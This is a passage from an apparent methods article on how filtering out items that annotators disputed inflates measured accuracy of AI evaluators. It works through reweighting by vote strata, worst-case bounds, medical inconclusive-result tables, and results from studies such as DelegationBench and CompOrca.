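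The model also assumes that the log odds of a correct judgment change linearly with agreement. If accuracy falls sharply only on the closest votes, the model will miss the drop, so the builder should plot the strata beside the fitted curve. Too few votes are again a problem, because random errors in measured agreement usually make b₁ too small. Elie and Coste point out that regression doesn't remove the need to study patients similar to those the test will serve. Likewise, a regression fitted only to unanimous items can't estimate the effect of disagreement.

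## Reweighting accuracy to the cases expected in use

Once a builder has published accuracy for each stratum, anyone can combine the rows again in the proportions that their own cases will have. The weighted average estimates deployment accuracy:

deployment accuracy = sum over strata of (share in use × stratum accuracy)

Suppose someone wants to use the evaluator from the invented gold set on more contentious material. They expect 40% of cases to get a 5–0 vote, 30% a 4–1 vote and 30% a 3–2 vote.

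| Vote | Items | Share of gold set | Share in use | Evaluator accuracy | Share in use × accuracy | Part of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 600 | 60% | 40% | 92% | 36.8% | 9% |
| 4–1 | 250 | 25% | 30% | 80% | 24.0% | 26% |
| 3–2 | 150 | 15% | 30% | 60% | 18.0% | 65% |
| All | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | – | 78.8% | 100% |

Accuracy on the items kept by a unanimity filter was 92%, which is 13.2 points higher than the accuracy expected in deployment. The filter accounts for 7.8 of those points. The other 5.4 arise because the gold set has fewer disputed items than this user will meet.

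Weighting individual items gives the same answer. Each item's weight is its stratum's share of cases in use divided by the stratum's share of the gold set. The weights are 0.67 for a 5–0 item, 1.2 for a 4–1 item and 2 for a 3–2 item. The COVID-19 antibody study used weights of this kind.

### Small strata with large weights

A weighted average is less precise than a plain one if it relies heavily on small strata. If the shares in use are exact, then

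standard error = √( sum over strata of share² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / items )

In the example, the standard error is 1.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 82%. With the gold set's own shares, the standard error would be 1.1 points. The 150 items with 3–2 votes make up 15% of the gold set but account for 65% of the reweighted estimate's variance. Because the formula squares the shares, precision falls quickly as the weight on a small stratum grows. If 60% of cases in use were 3–2 and the other two strata had 20% each, the estimate would be 70.4%, with a standard error of 2.5 points.

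The interval for the inflation must be calculated separately because the 5–0 row contributes to both accuracies. The inflation has a standard error of 1.6 points, which gives an interval of about 10 to 16 points.

A builder who hasn't collected the labels yet can avoid much of this loss by sampling the strata in proportion to their shares in use. Splitting 1,000 items into 400, 300 and 300 would reduce the estimate's standard error from 1.5 to 1.2 points. The theoretically best split, which puts extra labels where accuracy is closest to 50%, is hardly any better.

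Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, got a similar result when they simulated checking 200 of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They grouped the answers by the confidence the model had reported. Sampling in proportion to group size gave a typical error of 2.46 points in the estimated accuracy, compared with 2.41 for the best split and 4.56 for an equal number from every group. The equal split did worse than a plain random sample of 200, which would give an error of about 2.8, because it used too many labels on tiny groups.

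Sampling equal numbers can still be the right choice for studying a rare label. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a check on a model that finds paragraphs about wages. A random sample of 600 paragraphs would contain only about 42 about wages. In a simulation, taking 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the model's scores instead, then reweighting, reduced the variance of the recall estimate by a factor of almost three.

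The most useful cases for comparing two judges are the ones on which they differ. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252, plus another 252 on which the judges agreed. With both groups weighted by their frequency, DeepSeek matched the researcher on 91.4% of responses and Claude on 90.0%. The published figures imply unweighted scores of about 76% and 68%, which would have made both judges look much worse and exaggerated the gap between them. Because the researcher labelled every disagreement, the 1.4-point gap has no sampling error within the 3,000 responses, although it depends on one person's labels.

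### Estimating the shares in use

The most reliable way to find the shares in use is to have annotators vote on a random sample of real cases. They should be the same kind of annotators who labelled the gold set, because experts and crowd workers may disagree about different things.

The number of annotators per item should also be the same. In the example, 40% of real cases get a 5–0 vote from five annotators. If only three had voted, about 55% of cases would have been unanimous. Giving the 5–0 row a weight of 55% and splitting the rest evenly would produce an accuracy estimate of 82.1% instead of 78.8%.

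With a sample of 100 real cases, uncertainty about the shares raises the standard error of the estimate from 1.5 to 2.0 points. Reweighting is still more precise than scoring the evaluator directly on those 100 cases, which the builder could do now that they have labels. The direct score would have a standard error of 4.1 points. Reweighting does better because it uses the 100 cases only to estimate the shares, and takes the accuracies from the 1,000 items in the gold set.

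A cheaper option is to predict from the text which cases people would dispute, though *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports that such work is still scarce. Simple features may not help much. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined six, and only length had a statistically significant link with disagreement among human coders, who disagreed more about longer texts.

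Language models can also make these predictions. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tests whether a model is more uncertain about the items that divide people, and how close its predicted split is to the real one. A model can do well on the first test and still underestimate disagreement on every item, which would put too much weight on the 5–0 row when reweighting.

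A builder can correct the predicted shares if a sample with real votes shows how often the predictor is wrong. Suppose it flags 70% of disputed items and 20% of unanimous ones, and then flags 50% of the cases in use. The disputed share d must satisfy

0.7d + 0.2(1 − d) = 0.5

so d is 60%, not 50%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Choi and colleagues apply to the verdicts of LLM judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that it stays unbiased even if the two labels are more or less common in use than in the checked sample, as long as the error rates stay the same. Like the correction for wrong labels, however, it magnifies errors. Here an error of 3 points in the share of flagged cases becomes an error of 6 points in d.

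### Combining labels with predictions

Another use of predictions is to make a small human-labelled sample of real cases more precise. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, do this to compare translation systems. For evaluator accuracy, their formula becomes

accuracy = λ × (average prediction on unlabelled cases) + average of (result − λ × prediction) on labelled cases

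The result is 1 if the evaluator's verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. The prediction is any automatic guess at that result, and λ sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are poor. With plenty of unlabelled cases and the best λ, using predictions reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between predictions and results.

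Knowing how much annotators disagree would not save many labels by itself. In the example, knowing the exact vote split of every real case would explain only about 11% of the variation in whether the evaluator is right, so it would save about 11% of the labels. The evaluator gets some items right and others wrong in every stratum, and the vote split doesn't show which are which. Reweighting saves far more, but only because it takes the accuracy for each stratum from the gold set.

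Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much such corrections add to simple stratification. They estimated human preferences between responses and the quality of 19 question-answering systems, but the same arithmetic applies to an evaluator's accuracy. They hid the labels in human-labelled data sets, sorted the items into ten bins by an automatic score, revealed the labels for a proportional sample from each bin, and took the weighted average. In their main tests, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%. They recommend starting with the weighted average.

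They also tried using the first labels they revealed to decide where to sample the rest. On the question-answering systems this often improved the estimates, but ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. A builder who chooses items this way needs an interval that accounts for how the early labels affect later sampling.

### When accuracy carries over

Reweighting assumes that the evaluator is as accurate on 4–1 cases in use as on 4–1 items in the gold set, and likewise for the other strata. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) calls a similar assumption conditional exchangeability.

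Experience with medical tests suggests caution in reweighting, because a test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the patients tested, even though sensitivity concerns only people with the disease and specificity only people without it. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, warn that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* points out that sensitivity also depends on how severe the disease is in the patients studied. A test's sensitivity can therefore differ between two groups of patients who all have the disease, and an evaluator's accuracy can likewise differ between two groups of items that all have 4–1 votes.

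The reweighted estimate can be wrong if the topics in use differ from those in the test. The evaluator is 92% accurate on 5–0 items overall, but 95% accurate on those about mathematics and 86% on those about style. For someone who uses it to judge only style, the 5–0 row alone makes the reweighted estimate 2.4 points too high.

Accuracy within a stratum also depends on the balance of good and flawed answers. Suppose the evaluator is right about 95% of good answers and 65% of flawed ones in the 4–1 stratum, and the gold set has equal numbers of each. Its accuracy there is 80%. If only one answer in five is flawed in use, its accuracy on 4–1 cases rises to 89%, even though people disagree just as much. Splitting each stratum by label and weighting each group by its expected share in use would correct this, provided the two accuracies stay the same.

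An evaluator's accuracy may change when a different model writes the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, to measure how well LLM judges separate right answers from wrong ones. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it judged answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09, barely better than guessing, for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In mathematics the difference was smaller, and its interval included zero. A gold set of answers from last year's chatbots may therefore poorly predict an evaluator's accuracy on answers from this year's.

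Difficulty also depends on the type of error in an answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, planted different types of error in otherwise correct answers and tested seven judges. On a set of hard items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.7% overall and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.5%. But when the error was a missing qualification, Sonnet scored 59.2% and Haiku scored 11.3 points higher. The researchers chose these items because at least one of the judges got them wrong, so the exact figures are hard to generalise. They found a similar pattern on a set built without using the judges' mistakes, where the two judges best at noticing omissions were among the bottom three overall.

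The builder can also test the assumption by scoring the evaluator on the sample of real cases that supplies the shares and comparing the result with the reweighted estimate. With 100 cases, the difference has a 95% margin of about 8 points, so the test would miss most realistic problems. With 400 cases, the margin is about 5 points. Comparing the strata one by one is also useful, because higher accuracy on clear cases could offset lower accuracy on disputed ones. If the results clearly differ, the direct score is the better estimate, despite its wider interval.

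### A corpus with few split votes

In *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026), reweighting made the apparent effect of a filter much smaller. Glass and Miron used the model LongCat-2.0 to label all 4.2 million examples in OpenOrca, a collection of requests and model-written responses for training language models. LongCat-2.0 read each example five times and decided each time whether the response complied with the request. Noncompliant responses include refusals and replies that a question has no answer in the text provided.

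The five votes came from one model, LongCat, so a split vote means that its verdict was unstable. Removing split votes therefore isn't human consensus filtering, although the arithmetic is the same.

The five passes unanimously labelled 94.75% of the examples compliant and 1.28% noncompliant, and split on the other 3.97%. To check the labels, Glass read 150 examples from each of these three groups without seeing the votes. A second person labelled 150 of the 450 and agreed with him on 96.7% of those. The table compares LongCat's labels with Glass's, first on this sample and then after reweighting the groups to match their proportions in the whole corpus.

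| LongCat's label | Examples | Agreement, sample | Agreement, corpus | Kappa, sample | Kappa, corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes only | 300 | 92.0% | 97.2% | 0.840 | 0.439 |
| Majority of five votes | 450 | 82.4% | 95.7% | 0.649 | 0.504 |
| One pass | 450 | 83.3% | 95.8% | 0.667 | 0.524 |

Dropping the split votes inflates agreement by 9.6 points in the sample but by only 1.5 points in the corpus, because split votes make up a third of the sample and less than 4% of the corpus. LongCat was no more accurate on split votes after reweighting. Its majority label was right on about 63% of them in the sample and, by calculation from the published figures, on about 60% at corpus proportions. If the reweighted accuracies held in a corpus where 20% of the votes were split, the inflation would be about 7.5 points.

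Reweighting also raised the score on unanimous votes, from 92.0% to 97.2%. LongCat had labelled half of the sampled unanimous examples noncompliant, and Glass agreed with only 86.7% of these labels. He agreed with 97.3% of the compliant labels, which make up nearly all the unanimous votes in the corpus.

In the sample, kappa was higher for unanimous votes than for the majority label on all examples, but at corpus proportions it was lower. Almost 99% of the unanimous examples in the corpus are labeled "compliant", so chance agreement on them is about 95%. Adding the split votes brings in many examples that Glass classified as noncompliant. This lowers actual agreement by 1.5 points but chance agreement by nearly 4, so kappa rises.

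These kappas depend on very few examples. Glass found noncompliance in four of the 150 examples that LongCat had unanimously labeled compliant. Reweighted to corpus proportions, those four represent about 2.5% of all examples, twice the share that LongCat unanimously labeled noncompliant. If he had found one instead of four, the kappa for unanimous votes would have been about 0.73. Glass and Miron accept that four examples are too few to show how much noncompliance LongCat misses.

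A filter based on the model's own votes also can't remove a mistake that LongCat makes every time. Glass disagreed with 20 of the 150 unanimous noncompliant labels, and all of those errors passed the filter. Human annotators might have disagreed about different examples, so the 1.5 points can't be taken as the effect of a human consensus filter on this corpus.

### Reweighting by verdict

Reweighting changes little if the sample already has the mix of cases expected in use. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate desktop software. GPT-5.4 scores each attempt from its screenshots and a record of its actions, and attempts that score at least 0.75 become training data. To check these decisions, three people assessed 30 accepted and 30 rejected attempts for each of 16 applications. They confirmed 475 of the 480 acceptances and 455 of the 480 rejections, or 96.9%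 overall.

Shi and colleagues stratified by the judge's own verdicts, not by levels of human agreement, and weighted the strata by each application's real acceptance rate. This gave 97.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.94. Acceptance rates ranged from 46% to 59%, so a sample with equal numbers of both verdicts was already close to the real mix.

The weights would matter more for a weaker agent. If the judge accepted only 10% of attempts and remained as accurate on both accepted and rejected attempts, agreement would fall only to 95.2%. But the judge would reject about 32% of successful attempts, compared with about 5% when it accepts half. The reported false-negative rate of 5.2% is the share of rejected attempts that had succeeded. The share of successful attempts that were rejected is close to this figure only because the judge accepts about half of all attempts.

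Even this projection assumes that accuracy would carry over to a weaker agent. Of the 480 rejected attempts, 406 were partial successes and only 49 were complete failures. A weaker agent would probably fail completely more often, and complete failures should be easier to recognise, so 32% may be too high.

### When a stratum is missing

Reweighting can't replace a stratum that the filter removed completely. If a four-out-of-five rule deleted every 3–2 item from the invented gold set, there is no accuracy to multiply by the 30% share. A builder might scale up the other two weights so that they add up to 100%:

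(0.4 × 92% + 0.3 × 80%) / 0.7 = 86.9%

This figure is 8 points above the correct deployment accuracy of 78.8% because it assumes that the evaluator does as well on 3–2 cases as on the rest. Weighting individual items also fails, because 3–2 cases make up 30% of cases in use and the filtered set has none to weight.

Recovering even ten of the missing 3–2 items at random would let the builder estimate deployment accuracy, though with a large standard error of about 4.7 points. Without any of them, the builder can only calculate upper and lower bounds on that accuracy.

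## Bounding the inflation when the removed items are unavailable

Many builders publish only the items that passed the filter and, at best, the share they removed. Nobody can then score an evaluator on the removed items, but the inflation identity still limits how large the inflation can be.

### Bounds that assume nothing

Full-pool accuracy is r × kept accuracy + (1 − r) × removed accuracy. If the builder has published r, the removed accuracy is the only unknown, and it must lie between 0% and 100%. Putting in those two values gives

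r × kept accuracy ≤ full-pool accuracy ≤ r × kept accuracy + (1 − r)

In the invented gold set, a unanimity filter keeps 60% of the items, and the evaluator scores 92% on them. Its full-pool accuracy is therefore between 55.2% (0.6 × 92%), if it gets every removed item wrong, and 95.2%, if it gets every removed item right. The inflation is between −3.2 and 36.8 points. The actual accuracy is 84.2% and the actual inflation is 7.8 points, but someone with only the 600 kept items can't calculate either figure.

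The distance between the bounds always equals the share removed, so a bigger test doesn't narrow the gap. With 600,000 kept items instead of 600, and the same share removed, the bounds would still be 40 points apart. Sampling error also adds uncertainty, but here it moves each bound by only about 1.3 points.

Econometricians call this partial identification, because the data only narrow a quantity to a range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits the basic method for missing data to the economist Charles Manski, who proposed it in 1989. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran had already tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953, but gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful.

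Cochran's complaint applies to filters that remove a large share of the items. A unanimity filter on UPHELD would remove three quarters of them and leave bounds 75 percentage points apart. Zhang and Su removed only 15.6% of their pairs of drama scripts. Their best judge scored 85.1% on the rest, so its accuracy on the full pool must be between 71.9% and 87.4%.

### Adding assumptions

Narrower bounds require assumptions about the removed items. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding them one at a time and reporting how much each one shrinks the range. For the invented gold set, that looks like this:

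| Assumption about the removed items | Removed accuracy | Full-pool accuracy | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 55.2% to 95.2% | −3.2 to 36.8 |
| No easier than the kept items | 0% to 92% | 55.2% to 92.0% | 0 to 36.8 |
| No easier than the kept items, and no worse than chance | 50% to 92% | 75.2% to 92.0% | 0 to 16.8 |
| Exactly as easy as the kept items | 92% | 92.0% | 0 |

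Anyone who quotes a filtered score as the evaluator's general accuracy is relying on the bottom row. Manski calls the trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the ..." (quoted in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*).

The ceiling of 92% is reasonable if the filter used only human votes and the evaluator does worse on items that people find hard. Most published results by agreement level fit the second condition, but on the DICES safety conversations a Llama judge did better on disputed items than on clear ones. The ceiling is also unsafe if another filter had already selected difficult items. It fails completely if the scoring rule accepts any label with at least one vote, since either answer to a disputed yes/no item then counts as correct.

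If the builder publishes accuracy by stratum, the ceiling on removed accuracy can be lower. Suppose a four-out-of-five rule has deleted the 3–2 items. The evaluator scores 80% on 4–1 items and probably does no better on 3–2 items. If removed accuracy is between 50% and 80%, full-pool accuracy is between 82.7% and 87.2%, and the inflation is between 1.3 and 5.8 points. With the same limits, deployment accuracy for the user who expects 30% of cases to split 3–2 is between 75.8% and 84.8%, a range that contains the correct 78.8%.

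The floor is 50% only when there are two possible answers, because that is what guessing gives. Guessing gives 25% with four answers and about 10% with ten steps to choose from. Refusals and ties can push an evaluator below the floor if they count as errors.

An evaluator can do worse than guessing if it has a bias that matters most on close calls. Suppose annotators slightly prefer the shorter of two good answers, while the evaluator nearly always picks the longer one. If it therefore scored 40% on the removed items, its full-pool accuracy would be 71.2%, below the supposed minimum of 75.2%. Selection can also push accuracy below chance. Llama 4 Maverick scored 34.7% on questions with two options after Pan and colleagues' filter was applied.

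A good evaluator also falls below 50% if most of the labels are wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) fits a statistical model to the results of many language models to find mislabelled benchmark items. Reward models matched the labels on the flagged items only 38% of the time, apart from one that matched 78% and may have been trained on the benchmark. The low figure is probably due in part to the method, which flags labels that don't fit the language models' answers. Majority labels on yes/no questions would be wrong more often than right only if annotators shared a misconception, which is possible on trick questions but unlikely across a whole stratum.

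Not every missing item needs a bound. In a survey of HIV in Malawi, some people's results were missing because of careless data collection and others because the person had refused a test or couldn't be found. <br>

*Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) treats data missing through carelessness, or because people moved away, as randomly missing and applies the worst case only to the rest of the missing data. A gold set builder can do the same. Suppose the set started with 1,100 items, of which 100 were lost to a software fault and 400 were removed for disagreement. Counting all 500 as unknown gives bounds 45 points apart, while setting the 100 aside narrows the gap to 40 points. This works only if the fault affected items at random, which some faults may not do. Time-outs, for example, may mostly affect long items.

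If the builder publishes the vote splits of the removed items, scoring against a randomly drawn annotator gives much tighter bounds with no assumptions. Any verdict scores 0.8 or 0.2 on a 4–1 item and 0.6 or 0.4 on a 3–2 item. Full-pool accuracy under this rule is therefore between 66.2% and 84.2%, a range of 18 points instead of 40.

If r isn't published, a reader can still calculate what fraction of the items the filter would have had to remove to change a decision. If the evaluator's accuracy on the removed items is at least 50%, its full-pool accuracy can be below 80% only if the filter removed more than 28.6% of the items.

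### Seven unresolved scenarios in DelegationBench

The bounds are narrow enough to be useful for *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), which tests whether models can identify when an AI agent should ask its user before acting. Three annotators each chose one of four responses to each of 156 scenarios. All three chose differently on seven scenarios, and Pochampally scored the models on the other 149. The top model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, matched the majority on 73.4% of those, equivalent to 109.4 scenarios.

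If the evaluator got all seven unresolved scenarios wrong, its accuracy on the full set would be 109.4 / 156, or 70.1%. If it got them all right, the figure would be 74.6%. The inflation is therefore between −1.2 and 3.3 percentage points. If we assume that the evaluator does no worse than chance (25%) on these seven and no better than on the other scenarios, its accuracy on the full set is between 71.2% and 73.4%.

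These bounds allow for any label a later adjudicator might give the seven scenarios. They also show how much the ranking depends on those scenarios. Gemini 3.6 Flash is second with 71.9%, and its bounds are 68.7% and 73.2%, so the seven scenarios could put it first. Claude Sonnet 5 is third with 68.7% and trails the leader by almost exactly seven scenarios, so it could at best draw level.

The seven omitted items probably aren't typical. At least one annotator chose "refuse" on five of them, but "refuse" was the majority label on only one of the other 149. The benchmark had little evidence about refusals, and omitting these seven items removed much of it.

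Other scoring rules don't need bounds because they can use all 156 scenarios. Pochampally also reports Flash-Lite's agreement with each annotator on the full set, which was 65.4%, 57.3% and 78.8%. The average, 67.2%, is its expected score against a randomly drawn annotator. Three annotators also always produce a majority if the question is only whether the agent should act. Pochampally used the same 149 scenarios for that measure to keep the results comparable, but anyone can score all 156 from the published votes.

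### How medicine handles inconclusive results

Medical researchers meet a similar problem when a scan or blood test gives no clear answer. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, recommend adding a row for such results to the usual table of positives and negatives, which makes it a 3×2 table. Their example is a CT scan for bladder cancer:

| CT result | Cancer present | Cancer absent |
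|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

Leaving out the 111 inconclusive scans gives an accuracy of 627 out of 636, or 98.6%. Counting them all as errors gives the worst-case bound of 627 out of 747, or 83.9%. This equals the share of scans that were conclusive (85.1%) multiplied by the accuracy on those scans (98.6%).

*Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach* (Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey, 2012) evaluates a rule that applies this worst case to sick and healthy patients separately. An inconclusive result counts as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. On the bladder data, the rule lowers sensitivity from 94.2% to 87.8% and specificity from 99.8% to 83.0%. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* applies the rule to ChatGPT's inconclusive answers about 300 pelvic masses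 and also reports results with those answers excluded.

*A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) argues that the worst case is too harsh. It reanalyses the 26 studies of heart scans used by Schuetz and colleagues. Excluding unclear scans gave a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 87.4%, while counting them as errors, known as intention to diagnose, gave 91.7% and 76.2%. In simulations where a tenth of the results were missing at random, excluding them gave nearly unbiased estimates, and counting them as errors made both measures about 12% too low.

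Their argument holds if, among patients with the same disease status, whether a result is missing doesn't depend on what the test would have found. That may be true when results are missing because scans were blurred, but a consensus filter usually violates this condition because evaluators tend to make more mistakes on the items it removes.

Shinkins and colleagues suggest choosing the rule according to what happens to the patient. Patients with inconclusive CT scans would need a further bladder examination, as would those with positive scans. Grouping the two lowers the chance that a "positive" patient has cancer from 99% to 58%. For an evaluator that sends unclear cases to a person, the corresponding figure would be the share of those cases that needed a person.

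The extra row covers cases where the test under study gives no clear answer, such as an evaluator's refusals. On a disputed item, the reference is unclear instead. Pavlou and colleagues describe a 3×3 table for this, with an added column for patients whose reference result is indeterminate. A builder could use that column to publish the evaluator's verdicts on disputed items without scoring them. If 40 of the 400 verdicts in the invented gold set were refusals, the evaluator could be right on at most 360, and the upper bound on full-pool accuracy would fall from 95.2% to 91.2%.

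Few medical studies report enough data for such calculations. Shinkins and colleagues found that only 35% of 1,156 studies adequately reported inconclusive results. EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results* explains that the STARD reporting guideline asks researchers to state how they handled inconclusive results for both the test and the reference.

### Relabelling a sample

Relabelling a small random sample of the removed items narrows the range more reliably than assumptions do. The table shows what a builder would learn from relabelling some of the 400 items removed from the invented gold set, if accuracy on the sample equalled the true 72.5%.

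| Removed items relabelled | Standard error of the inflation (points) | 95% interval for the inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.6 | 0.7 to 14.9 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 2.8 to 12.8 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 4.2 to 11.4 |
| 200 | 1.3 | 5.2 to 10.4 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 5.8 to 9.8 |

Even 25 items give a slightly narrower range than the 0 to 16.8 points that came from assuming a floor and a ceiling. To plan a sample, let s be the standard error that the builder is willing to accept, and k and m the kept and removed accuracies. The number of items needed is about

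n = m(1 − m) / ( (s / (1 − r))² − k(1 − k) / (rN) )

For a margin of plus or minus 3 points, s is 1.53 points and n is about 150. Since m is unknown beforehand, assuming it is 50% is safer and raises n to about 190.

As with reweighting, the new votes should come from the same number and kind of annotators as the old ones. Some items may still end up without a label. If that happened to a fifth of the sample, as it did in Li and colleagues' review, the bounds on full-pool accuracy would be 8 points apart even before sampling error.

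If the removed items no longer exist, the builder can collect new ones from the same source, have five people vote on each, and test the evaluator on the ones the filter would reject. Since the filter rejects 40%, finding 100 disputed items takes about 250 new ones and 1,250 votes. If the evaluator's accuracy on the other 150 is far from 92%, or the disputed share is far from 40%, the new items differ from the old. Collecting new items also gives an estimate of r if the builder never published it.

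If the builder has the removed items but not their labels, they can still compare two evaluators by running both on those items. As with the two judges in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, only the items on which the evaluators disagree affect the gap between them. Suppose a second evaluator scores 85% on the kept items, 7 points behind the first. The kept items then contribute 4.2 points to the first evaluator's lead on the full pool, and without more information, the removed items could shift that lead by up to 40 points either way. If the two evaluators disagree on only 60 of the 400 removed items, the shift is at most 6 points, and labelling those 60 would give the exact lead.

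A language model's guesses at the missing labels can also tighten the worst-case bounds. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) used such guesses to make the bounds about 89% narrower on average in a partly simulated customer-service experiment. The guesses serve as a shadow variable, which must be related to the missing answer but, once that answer is known, unrelated to whether it is missing. A consensus filter may break this condition, because models tend to guess differently on the ambiguous items that it removes.

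### Extrapolating from a stricter filter

If the surviving items still have their vote counts, a builder can tighten the filter, measure how accuracy changes, and extrapolate the trend back to the full pool. This requires no new annotation, but the survivors must have at least two levels of agreement, and a unanimity filter leaves only one.

Suppose a four-out-of-five rule has removed the 150 items with 3–2 votes from the invented gold set. The evaluator scores 88.5% on the remaining 850 items and 92% on the 600 unanimous ones. To estimate accuracy on the full set, the builder could extend the trend in overall accuracy as the filter keeps more items, the trend in accuracy from 5–0 to 4–1 items, or the trend in the odds of a correct verdict, as in logistic regression.

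| Trend continued | Predicted accuracy on 3–2 items | Full-pool accuracy | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy by share of items kept | 74.4% | 86.4% | 2.1 |
| Accuracy by vote | 68.0% | 85.4% | 3.1 |
| Odds by vote | 58.2% | 83.9% | 4.5 |
| Actual figures | 60.0% | 84.2% | 4.3 |

All three methods fit the surviving data perfectly, yet the largest estimate of the inflation is more than twice the smallest. The odds method comes closest here only because the invented accuracies follow the pattern it assumes. Its prediction of 58.2% is also imprecise, with an interval from about 41% to 73% due to sampling error alone.

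The odds method sometimes fails when tested on real data sets that include all their strata. On MNLI, extrapolating from the two clearer strata would have predicted 61% accuracy on the most disputed items, which is what Elangovan and colleagues found. On SNLI, it would have predicted 71%, but the judge scored 61%. On UPHELD, the error goes the other way, with a prediction of about 55% and an actual score of 75.5%. The resulting error in full-pool accuracy depends on the size of the missing stratum. On SNLI, it would be only about 1.6 points, because the stratum holds 15% of the items.

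Extrapolation is least trustworthy when the removed items differ in kind from those kept. In DelegationBench, Flash-Lite matched the majority on 83.5% of unanimous scenarios and 62.0% of those decided two to one. Extending that decline to the seven unresolved scenarios, by an equal drop in accuracy or an equal proportional drop in odds, predicts accuracy of about 34% to 41% on them, which implies an inflation of 1.5 to 1.7 points. But those scenarios have no majority label, so the prediction means little until someone decides the right response to each.

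## How large the inflation is in published results

Few studies publish an evaluator's accuracy both on the items people agreed about and on the rest. These studies use different tasks and filters, but their results can all be expressed as the share of items retained, the accuracy on those items, the accuracy on the full pool, and the difference between the two accuracies. Researchers rarely calculate that difference, so the inflation figures below are derived from their published accuracies.

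### Ten models on DelegationBench

The newest results come from DelegationBench, Pochampally's test of when an AI agent should ask its user before acting. Each scenario consists of a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. In one, the user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes moving a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user could restore it for 30 days. In a second version, the agent proposes deleting the image permanently.

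Of the 156 scenarios, 96 form pairs like this one. The two versions differ in whether the user asked for the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the action can be undone, or who will see the result. The other 60 include paraphrases, instructions with a missing fact, and harmless actions described in risky-sounding words. A model has to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

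Three computer-science students with some background in AI labelled every scenario. They were unpaid, had no part in building the benchmark, and worked independently and without seeing the models' answers. All three chose the same response on 79 scenarios and two of the three agreed on 70, which leaves the seven unresolved ones.

Pochampally then ran ten models from five families through every scenario five times. The table shows how often they matched the majority label.

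| Model | 79 unanimous scenarios | 70 two-to-one scenarios | All 149 | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.5% | 62.0% | 73.4% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.3% | 60.3% | 71.9% | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.0% | 57.1% | 68.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.2% | 55.7% | 65.5% | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74.2% | 44.9% | 60.4% | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.4% | 47.1% | 60.0% | 11.4 |
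| Qwen 3.6 27B | 68.6% | 47.4% | 58.7% | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 41.7% | 58.1% | 14.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.3% | 44.6% | 54.5% | 8.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.8% | 39.1% | 50.6% | 10.2 |

Every model's accuracy was 18.5 to 31.0 points lower on the two-to-one scenarios than on the unanimous ones. A unanimity filter would keep 53% of the 149 scenarios and inflate measured accuracy by 8.7 to 14.6 points, or 10.8 on average.

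With so few scenarios, each inflation figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Flash-Lite's inflation could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 17 points, and the difference between Opus and Sol may be due to chance. The ten estimates are also not independent, because an unusual set of scenarios would affect all ten models.

Inflation had little to do with how good a model was (its correlation with accuracy on the kept scenarios is 0.12). Flash-Lite, the best model, leads GPT-OSS-20B, the worst, by 22.8 points on all 149 scenarios and by 22.7 on the unanimous ones. Filtering therefore left the gap between best and worst almost unchanged, whereas it may have widened that gap in the memory study and narrowed it for the COVID-19 antibody tests.

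### Why the models did worse on disputed scenarios

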